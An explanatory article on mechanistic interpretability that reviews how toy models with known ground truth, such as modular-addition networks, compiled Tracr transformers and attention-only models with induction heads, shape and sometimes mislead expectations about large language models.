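# How toy models with known ground truth shape expectations about large AI models

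## What a toy model with known ground truth is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Much of the field's knowledge comes from toy models, which are small networks or small artificial tasks that researchers build to be completely analysable. A toy model has a known ground truth when researchers know the correct answer to some question about it without relying on the method they are testing.

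In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and anyone with a calculator can check the network's answer to each one. The mathematics is well understood, so researchers can also write out algorithms that produce the right answers and compare each one with the network's weights.

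A language model given the words "The paintings in the hall" will very probably continue with "are" rather than "is", so it has somehow kept track of a plural subject across a singular noun. It may have tracked that the subject is plural, that the last noun before a preposition was plural, or some mixture that no grammar book names. Nobody has a list of the model's true features to check a guess against. Access to the model's internals does not solve this. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers can read every parameter of a model and every internal response to a prompt, and still be unable to predict what it will do with the next prompt.

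### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, here simply the five words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The addition network uses vectors of 128 numbers; large models can use tens of thousands. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and each layer adds its output to the running vector at each position. That running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, layer n computes

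h′ = hₙ₋₁ + Attention(hₙ₋₁), and then hₙ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The last vector is therefore the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. A final matrix then turns the vector at "hall" into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, including "are" and "is".

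Attention heads move information between positions. At "hall", a head computes one vector (the query) from the stream at that position and another (the key) from the stream at each position so far. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to add a weighted sum of information from those positions to the stream at "hall". A head with most of its weight on "paintings" could copy the information that this word is plural to "hall". The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works at each position separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero) and writes the result back to the stream.

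A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as, perhaps, whether a sentence's subject is plural. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the active features add up, as in x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W is a feature's direction and x is how strongly the feature is active. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the feature itself may be a complicated function of the sentence. If plurality has such a direction, researchers can measure it with a dot product and increase or decrease it by adding or subtracting the direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats linearity as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

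To look for the plural, a researcher might train a probe. They would label the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural, record the activations at the last word of each sentence, and fit a small classifier to those activations. If the classifier does well, the activations contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on "The painting in the hall", save the activations of one component, and insert them into the run on "The paintings in the hall". They can define a measure M as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The component's effect is M in the normal run minus M in the patched run. If patching a single head removes most of the preference for "are", that head matters for the model's choice of verb.

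A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. For example, one circuit might consist of the head that moves the plural to "hall" and the neurons that then raise the logit of "are". Real circuits are rarely this simple. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Quanta Magazine also reports cases of self-repair, in which researchers switched off one part of a model and other parts took over its function. A patching result on the painting sentence can therefore be hard to interpret, and with a language model there is no independent answer to compare it with.

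### Four kinds of ground truth

Toys differ in which part of the answer the researcher has in advance.

**A known function.** In modular addition, researchers know the right output for every input, so they can check a network's behaviour exhaustively. They can also reject any proposed algorithm that gets a sum wrong where the network gets it right. But they may not know which algorithm the network uses, or even all the algorithms it could use. Nanda and colleagues found that their network placed the numbers on a circle and added angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some added angles, which the team called the Clock algorithm. Others used the Pizza, a previously undescribed algorithm that takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and finds which slice of the disc it falls in. Small changes to the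 settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned.

Something similar happened with networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Barez and colleagues recount how three teams studied the learned algorithm, all knowing the correct output for every input. The first published an explanation in 2023, the second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and the third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

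Suppose a network sees only the list of moves in games of Othello and learns to predict which moves are legal next. It never receives the board, but the rules fix the position after every move, so the researcher knows what is on each square and can check a probe's reading of it. Language provides this kind of ground truth only in part. A grammarian can label the subject of a sentence as plural, but no rulebook lists everything else that a model might need to track. Even in Othello, knowing the board does not show whether the network uses the position that the probe reads, or in what form the network stores it.

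Real models come with no list of their features, so Elhage and colleagues wrote a list first and generated data from it. Each artificial feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one experiment, a network had to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Each feature's direction is a column of the weight matrix, so a researcher can look up which features the network kept, which it dropped, and which overlap. This overlap, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. The features of real language may not behave like these. The team gave every feature the same probability of being zero and described the even spread of values as an arbitrary choice.

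Some toy models have a known mechanism because the researcher writes the weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds a flag for whether the token is x, and one holds the running fraction. An MLP layer sets the flag, and an attention head averages it over the tokens so far. An interpretability tool is wrong if it reports a different computation.

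It is still unclear whether trained networks resemble compiled ones. A compiled network wastefully reserves separate dimensions for every variable. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress a compiled sorting program into fewer dimensions, the smaller network still sorted almost perfectly. But its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The smaller network appeared to encode each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. So even this restricted training made the original's labels unreliable for the compressed network.

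Researchers know exactly how a compiled network works because they build its weights from a program instead of training it, but this also makes it less like a language model. A network trained to do addition finds its own solution, as a language model does, and the researcher then has to work out what it found.

Circuits that researchers have reverse-engineered in language models are not ground truth in this sense, although people use them as benchmarks. Lindner and colleagues warn that such knowledge can be incomplete or wrong even after careful analysis. They give the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that help continue repeated sequences. The first account of how these heads explain learning from context had to be amended even for small attention-only transformers. Knowledge of these circuits also comes from the same family of methods that the benchmark would test,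 so it is not independent of them.

### Why researchers turned to toys

Before 2021, the most ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer networks studied image models. In December of that year, Elhage and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, turned to transformers and found it most fruitful to start with the simplest ones and work up. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. They left out the MLPs partly because they had made much less progress understanding them, which they called a major weakness of the work.

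Toy models were attractive partly because studying them takes little compute. The addition network has one layer, four heads and 512 MLP neurons, whereas Barez and colleagues report that just training one current type of interpretability tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU hours. Toy models were also small enough to understand completely. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered their network's algorithm, which was valuable in itself at the time. Nanda believed that most machine-learning researchers considered such attempts doomed, and in a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, offered the result as evidence that this kind of understanding is possible.

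Researchers also lacked an agreed standard of success in large models. Lindner and colleagues saw little consensus on evaluation in 2023, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the absence of accepted metrics among the field's main problems, and Barez and colleagues still found widely accepted standards lacking in 2026. Neuroscientists who study large artificial networks have the same problem, and an article in The Transmitter recommends toy models to them for that reason. Anthropic's researchers have also kept using toy models. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly built new ones to study a problem they had met when analysing full-size language models.

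### Four kinds of expectation

An expectation is what a researcher assumes about a large model, based on a toy model, before checking it in the large one. It can concern four different things, each of which needs a different test.

1. **Representations**: what a network stores and in what form. Researchers can test this with probes and by pushing activations along a proposed direction.
2. **Algorithms**: how a network gets from input to output. Elhage and colleagues hoped in 2021 to find simple algorithmic patterns that they could then apply to larger models. A test has to intervene on the components involved, usually by patching.
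3. **Learning**: when and how an ability appears in training. The addition network fitted its training examples early and got the remaining sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues presented this as a case study in how new abilities emerge in neural networks. To test it in a language model, researchers need saved copies from throughout training, since the finished model will not do.
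4. **Methods**: whether a tool that gives the right answer in a toy will also give it in a large model.

Expectations about methods are hard to check properly on large models, because the check requires a known ground truth, which these models lack. Researchers use indirect scores instead, and these can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits that four automated discovery methods had found in pretrained language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. Lindner and colleagues called success on compiled models a minimum bar rather than a full validation.

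A single toy model can raise all four kinds of expectation, and each can fail separately. Modular addition suggests that networks store numbers on circles, that they add by adding angles, that they generalise late in training, and that analysing activations as waves is a good way to find all this out. A language model could well store numbers on circles but add them in some other way, for example.

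### What counts as a test

An expectation about whether a toy result will carry over is evidence only if someone wrote it down beforehand, because it is easy to claim afterwards that everyone expected it to, or that nobody did. The expectation has been tested only when someone has looked for the same result in a model trained on ordinary text. If the result is there, the finding transfers. Checking a second, larger toy model is not such a test, and a finding that transfers to a small language model may not transfer to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

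Some papers state which of their results should carry over to real networks, so readers can check later findings against them. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that superposition itself was likely to generalise to real networks, but that their results on its geometry and on learning dynamics were much more uncertain. Other expectations come more from readers than from the papers. Nanda and colleagues described their measures of training progress as specific to small networks on one algorithmic task, so a reader who expected those measures to work unchanged on a language model did not get that idea from the paper.

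## Attention-only transformers and the induction head

The attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2021 fit the definition of a toy with known ground truth less well than modular addition does, because they were trained on real text, for which nobody had a list of correct answers. But a small transformer without MLPs is close to linear, so the team could multiply its weight matrices together and read the products as tables relating one token to another. They started with no attention layers and added one at a time. At two layers they found induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

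That finding led to two expectations about large models, and they have fared very differently. The first is that large models contain induction heads. The second is that these heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to do better by using the text it has already received.

### Zero layers and one layer

With no attention layers, only the first and last steps of a transformer remain:

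logits = W_U W_E x

Here W_E turns the current token x into a vector, and W_U turns that vector into logits. No information moves between positions, so such a network can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. After "Barack", for example, it can assign a high probability to "Obama".

One attention layer adds a contribution from every earlier token y, through every head:

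logits = W_U W_E x + Σ a(x, y) · W_U W_OV W_E y

The weight a(x, y) is how much attention the head at x gives to y, and W_OV determines what the head copies. Each head therefore has two tables, one scoring how strongly any token x attends to any token y and the other listing the effect of y on every possible next token. Together they describe skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "y … x z". For example, a head at "in" might attend to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit of "mind". With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the team searched for the largest entries. Most of these showed copying, in which the head attended to an earlier token and made the same token more likely to come next. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied.

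The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because what it copies depends only on "keep". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

### Why skip-trigrams are only an approximation

The 2021 paper described one-layer models as a combination of bigrams and skip-trigrams, and concluded that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in them. This description is not mathematically exact. A head that attends more to one token attends less to the others, so the effect of a word such as "keep" depends on what else is in the sentence. The paper mentions this dependence in a footnote, but a small counterexample shows how much it matters.

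Skip-trigrams cannot correctly predict the letter after Q in all four strings of a language made up of KMQT, KNQF, LMQF and LNQT. In a skip-trigram model, each letter before Q adds a fixed amount, written k, l, m or n, to the score for T over F. The first and last strings require k + m > 0 and l + n > 0, so the four amounts must add up to more than zero. The middle two require k + n < 0 and l + m < 0, so the same four amounts must add up to less than zero. A bigram term for Q does not remove this contradiction, because it shifts both totals equally.

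A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve this task. If L is present, the first head attends almost entirely to L and copies nothing from it. If L is absent, the head attends to M or N, and makes T more likely for M and F more likely for N. The second head does the same with K in place of L, except that it makes F more likely for M and T more likely for N.

Researchers can still describe this network as a set of skip-trigrams that compete for attention. But then no entry in the tables has a fixed effect, and interpreting any entry requires knowing which tokens occur together in real text. This is a fairly serious correction, since the one-layer model was the one that seemed most likely to be completely understood.

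### How two layers make an induction head

In a two-layer model, heads can compose because those in the second layer read a residual stream that the first layer has changed. The first layer can alter a later head's queries, its keys or the information it copies. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the important changes were to the keys.

Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace", with one token for each word, and "Ada" later appears again. This pattern is usually written A B … A, and the correct next token is B.

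1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Lovelace" attends one position back. It adds to the stream at "Lovelace" the information that the token before it was "Ada".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" computes a query from the current token. Its keys come from the information about predecessors, so the key at "Lovelace" encodes "Ada". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Lovelace".
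3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit of "Lovelace".

The same procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "Lovelace" carries no information about the word before it, so the query has nothing to match. Attending to the earlier "Ada" would not help, because the stream there cannot contain a word that comes later. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do this task. *Attention with Markov* reports that, when trained on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, transformers with two or more layers consistently develop induction heads, whereas one-layer models often get stuck predicting from overall token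 frequencies.

This part of the toy also needed a correction, because a bug in the 2021 team's software had hidden some of the composition between heads. The corrected diagram kept the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above are therefore the minimal version of the mechanism, and even the two-layer model used a more elaborate one.

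### Repeated random tokens

To check their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeated it. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help predict these tokens, but the correct next token is known from the second copy onwards. If the sequence has T tokens, an induction head at position i of the second copy should attend to position i − T + 1, just after the current token's previous occurrence. A head's induction score is the average attention it gives to these positions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this test, with 50 random tokens repeated once.

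This test works unchanged on a model of any size, unlike most ground truth from toy models. But a high score only shows what a head does with random tokens, and the same head may do other things in ordinary text.

### Large models do contain induction heads

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that large models form many induction heads, built on previous-token heads as in the toy model. This was only partly a forecast, because they had already looked at some large models. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave detailed evidence from 34 transformers examined over the course of training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. The largest series ran from 13 million parameters and 4 layers to 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Every standard model with more than one layer formed induction heads.

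*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) later found consistent results in eight small open models, with top induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978. A random head would score about 0.011.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied the other half of the circuit as a test case for a wider theory of when findings generalise. Trott used Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. The study covered nine training runs from different random starting points at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Trott measured each head's average attention from each token to the one before it, using sentences from ten English stories.

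In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and reached higher peaks. The heads' location was much less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. So a researcher who finds such a head in one model can expect to find one in the next, but can't count on it being in the same place. But Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test whether they contribute to induction or to anything else.

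The behaviour of induction heads has clearly transferred from the toy model to large models, but the evidence that the toy's exact algorithm has transferred is thinner. Reading a mechanism from the weights is much harder in models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. A different mechanism can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, they saw signs of one in which an earlier head looks up the position where the current token last appeared, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

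### The case that they explain in-context learning

The 2021 paper also said that induction heads appear to be a central driver of in-context learning "in language models of all sizes". Olsson and colleagues developed this into the hypothesis that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, since a model that makes good use of context should predict the later token better.

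In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The change was visible as a bump in the training loss, where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

To test for causation rather than correlation, the team modified the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key, which gives a single layer what it needs for induction. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change too, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The team also ablated heads, removing a head's output and measuring how much worse the model performed. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from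 the induction heads.

They had no ablations for the full-scale models, and only about 15 saved copies of each from training, compared with 200 for the small ones. They graded their own evidence accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
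| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team also gave examples of induction heads in large models doing more than literal copying. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the matching word in an earlier translation of a sentence. Another helped to sort phrases such as "purple frog" into categories, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do a lot, but a few chosen heads can't show how much. The team also offered a rival explanation, that other kinds of composing heads might form at the same time and might together matter more than induction heads in large models.

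Later papers repeated the result with less of this caution. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes induction heads as assumed to be critical for in-context learning in large models, though it warns that the theory leaves out MLPs. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) omits the "might" when it summarises the 2022 paper as arguing that induction heads are the primary mechanism for in-context learning in transformers.

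### Function-vector heads

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and end with an eleventh word, and the model has to work out the task and answer. Olsson and colleagues said explicitly that they were measuring something else. Their results also contained a hint that the difference mattered. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had roughly the same score, which would be strange if the score tracked few-shot ability.

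Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested both meanings in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task the examples demonstrate. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

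The top 2% of heads of each type barely overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap. But FV heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so removing induction heads can easily remove some FV heads too. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ablated each type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still reduced it seriously. The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally, so a researcher studying only small models would have had little reason to suspect the difference.

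The comparison somewhat favours FV heads, because Yin and Steinhardt picked them for their effect on few-shot prompts but picked induction heads for their attention to random tokens. Evaluating the ablations on tasks that weren't used to find the FV heads reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Still, if induction heads did most few-shot learning in large models, removing them should hurt performance more than removing random heads.

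The result reversed on the 2022 measure, the gap between early and late tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original hypothesis therefore keeps some support under its own definition but fails under the one most readers had in mind.

Induction heads may also help few-shot learning to develop. In the Pythia models, they appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function vector (FV) heads appeared at about step 16,000. Many FV heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex FV mechanism. This fits the 2022 paper's caveat that its case was stronger for the moment of abrupt change than for the end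 of training.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suggests that a model need not be very good at copying to learn more abstract in-context tasks. It describes a training method that masks selected positions to discourage copying. Accuracy on repeated random tokens fell by 66% compared with a normally trained model, yet the model still learned the more abstract tasks, and without the usual bump in the loss. Some copying survived, so this does not show that models can do without induction altogether.

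Induction heads matter most in tasks that involve repetition or order. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences and found that ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads hurt the recall of items in order more than removing random heads did. Copying can also depend on MLPs, which the 2021 toy model left out. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, ablating the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

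The balance between induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers. The other two models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, but in all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

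## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113. Unlike the attention-only models, it has an MLP and a task whose correct output is known for every input. Modular addition has since become a standard test case for reverse-engineering networks, but researchers still disagree about which algorithm these networks use.

### The set-up

Each input is a number a, a number b and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. The team trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, about 3,800 sums, and tested it on the rest. Training ran for 40,000 passes through the training sums with a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it up.

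Weight decay matters because a network can memorise 3,800 sums, and this one did so first. But a general method for addition needs smaller weights than memorised answers do, so weight decay eventually favours the general method. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the team's networks never learned to add pairs they had not seen.

### Adding angles

The network places numbers on circles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The number a sits at angle wa, so counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle k times. The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described has three steps.

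1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a few different frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

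   and add up the results for all the frequencies.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b modulo 113.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that it can store in its weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which a matrix of fixed weights cannot do. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it copies by its attention weights, and both depend on the input. Two of the network's four heads formed products this way, each for a single frequency. The other two mostly made the embeddings larger.

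The same method works on a twelve-hour clock, where frequency 1 puts the numbers 30 degrees apart. The angles for 8 and 6 are 240 and 180 degrees, which add up to 420 degrees. This is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. In step 2, 8 has cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87, while 6 has cosine −1 and sine 0. The sum has cosine (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and sine (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which are the coordinates of 2.

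Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, but only just. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Frequency 5 places consecutive numbers 150 degrees apart, so these neighbours end up far from 2:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
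| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Adding the second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one from 0.13 to 1. Even if the total is halved to allow for the second frequency, the gap is almost four times as large as before. A network with a small gap has to multiply all its scores by a large factor to give the right answer a high probability, and weight decay penalises the large weights this takes. The real network would also have a small gap with frequency 14 alone, because an answer that is wrong by 8 would score 0.998, but frequency 35 gives that answer −0.990.

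### The evidence for this algorithm

A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial magnitude. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The activity of the MLP neurons was periodic too. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

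The output weights matched step 3. They read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained more than 90% of the variance. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the final scores.

The team also ablated parts of the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the theory left out were hurting performance overall. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing.

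Four more runs with different starting weights gave similar results, although each used only three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. The team also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. They reported that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised used some version of the algorithm.

This is strong evidence for steps 1 and 3, but step 2 is less certain. The two heads that multiply cover only two of the five frequencies, so the MLP has to produce the products for the other three, and its ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original account did not explain this.

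### The Pizza algorithm

The Pizza algorithm of Zhong and colleagues does step 2 without multiplication. It uses the point halfway between the two numbers' points on the circle, and this midpoint usually lies inside the circle. The original method, which they call the Clock, ends at another point on the circle.

On the twelve-hour clock, 8 + 6 gives 2, and the point halfway between 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. The sum 1 + 1 also gives 2, and its halfway point is on the opposite side, at 30 degrees. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the straight line through 30 and 210 degrees. Doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the position of 2. So the network only has to determine which line the halfway point is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

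The network can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the Pizza algorithm is well suited to an MLP.

But the Pizza has a weakness. The sum 10 + 4 also gives 2, but 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their halfway point is the centre, which has no angle at all. The scores of the two algorithms for an answer c differ by exactly this effect:

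Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

With frequency 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for every pair that adds up to 2 modulo 12. The Pizza gives it 1 for 7 + 7, 0.87 for 8 + 6, 0.5 for 11 + 3, and 0 for 10 + 4, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle. With an odd modulus, such as the team's 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When the team reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

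This difference lets researchers tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score for the correct answer depends on the distance between a and b. The team's measure, distance irrelevance, runs from 0, where the score depends only on that distance, to 1, where the distance has no effect. It was 0.17 for their example Pizza network and 0.85 for their example Clock network.

Another test compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The Pizza averages the embeddings, so a change to either has the same effect, while the Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the responses was 99% for the Pizza network and 33% for the Clock network, where 100% means identical responses.

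For each of the Pizza network's main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. So a researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have considered it a reasonable, if imperfect, description of this network.

The algorithm a network learned depended largely on its attention. The team blended ordinary attention with constant attention, which always gives both numbers equal weight. Mostly constant attention led to the Pizza and mostly ordinary attention to the Clock, with some possible hybrids in between. But after several tries, the team also got a network with ordinary attention to learn the Pizza by making it eight times as wide.

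Many networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict standard for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every generalising network uses a version of one algorithm, although many of the networks had altered attention.

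### Three explanations of one network

Even if networks can find more than one way to add, they may still share a more general method. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, looked for one by training small networks on other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that satisfies a few conditions. Addition modulo 113 is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

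Mathematicians can represent each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks' embeddings turn a and b into such matrices, the MLP multiplies them, and the output multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The network then scores c by the trace of the result, which is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and is highest for the right answer. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. A rotation by θ has trace 2cos θ, so the original algorithm is a special case of the new one.

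The evidence was much like that for modular addition. In the network the team studied most closely, which was trained on S5, traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the final scores. They could recover the multiplied matrices almost exactly from the MLP's activations. Deleting the larger family's products raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and found a different algorithm. It uses cosets, which are sets of reorderings, such as all those that put object 1 in fifth place. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the first reordering to one that depends on the second, and the two cancel if the combined reordering is in the neuron's set. A neuron that fires therefore rules out every answer in its set. There are 25 sets of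 this kind, one for each object in each place, and knowing which ones contain the answer is enough to identify it.

Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argued that the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts how many cosets the true answer and a candidate share. They also tested a prediction that doesn't follow from matrix multiplication. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its two numbers have a negative sum, just as it does when they cancel. If the network relies on whether the numbers cancel, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. When they made this change, the average loss over 128 networks fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth.

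Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both earlier teams had noticed real properties of the neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors, and the network computes its answer from pairs of those vectors. The matches with matrix families and with cosets both follow from this.

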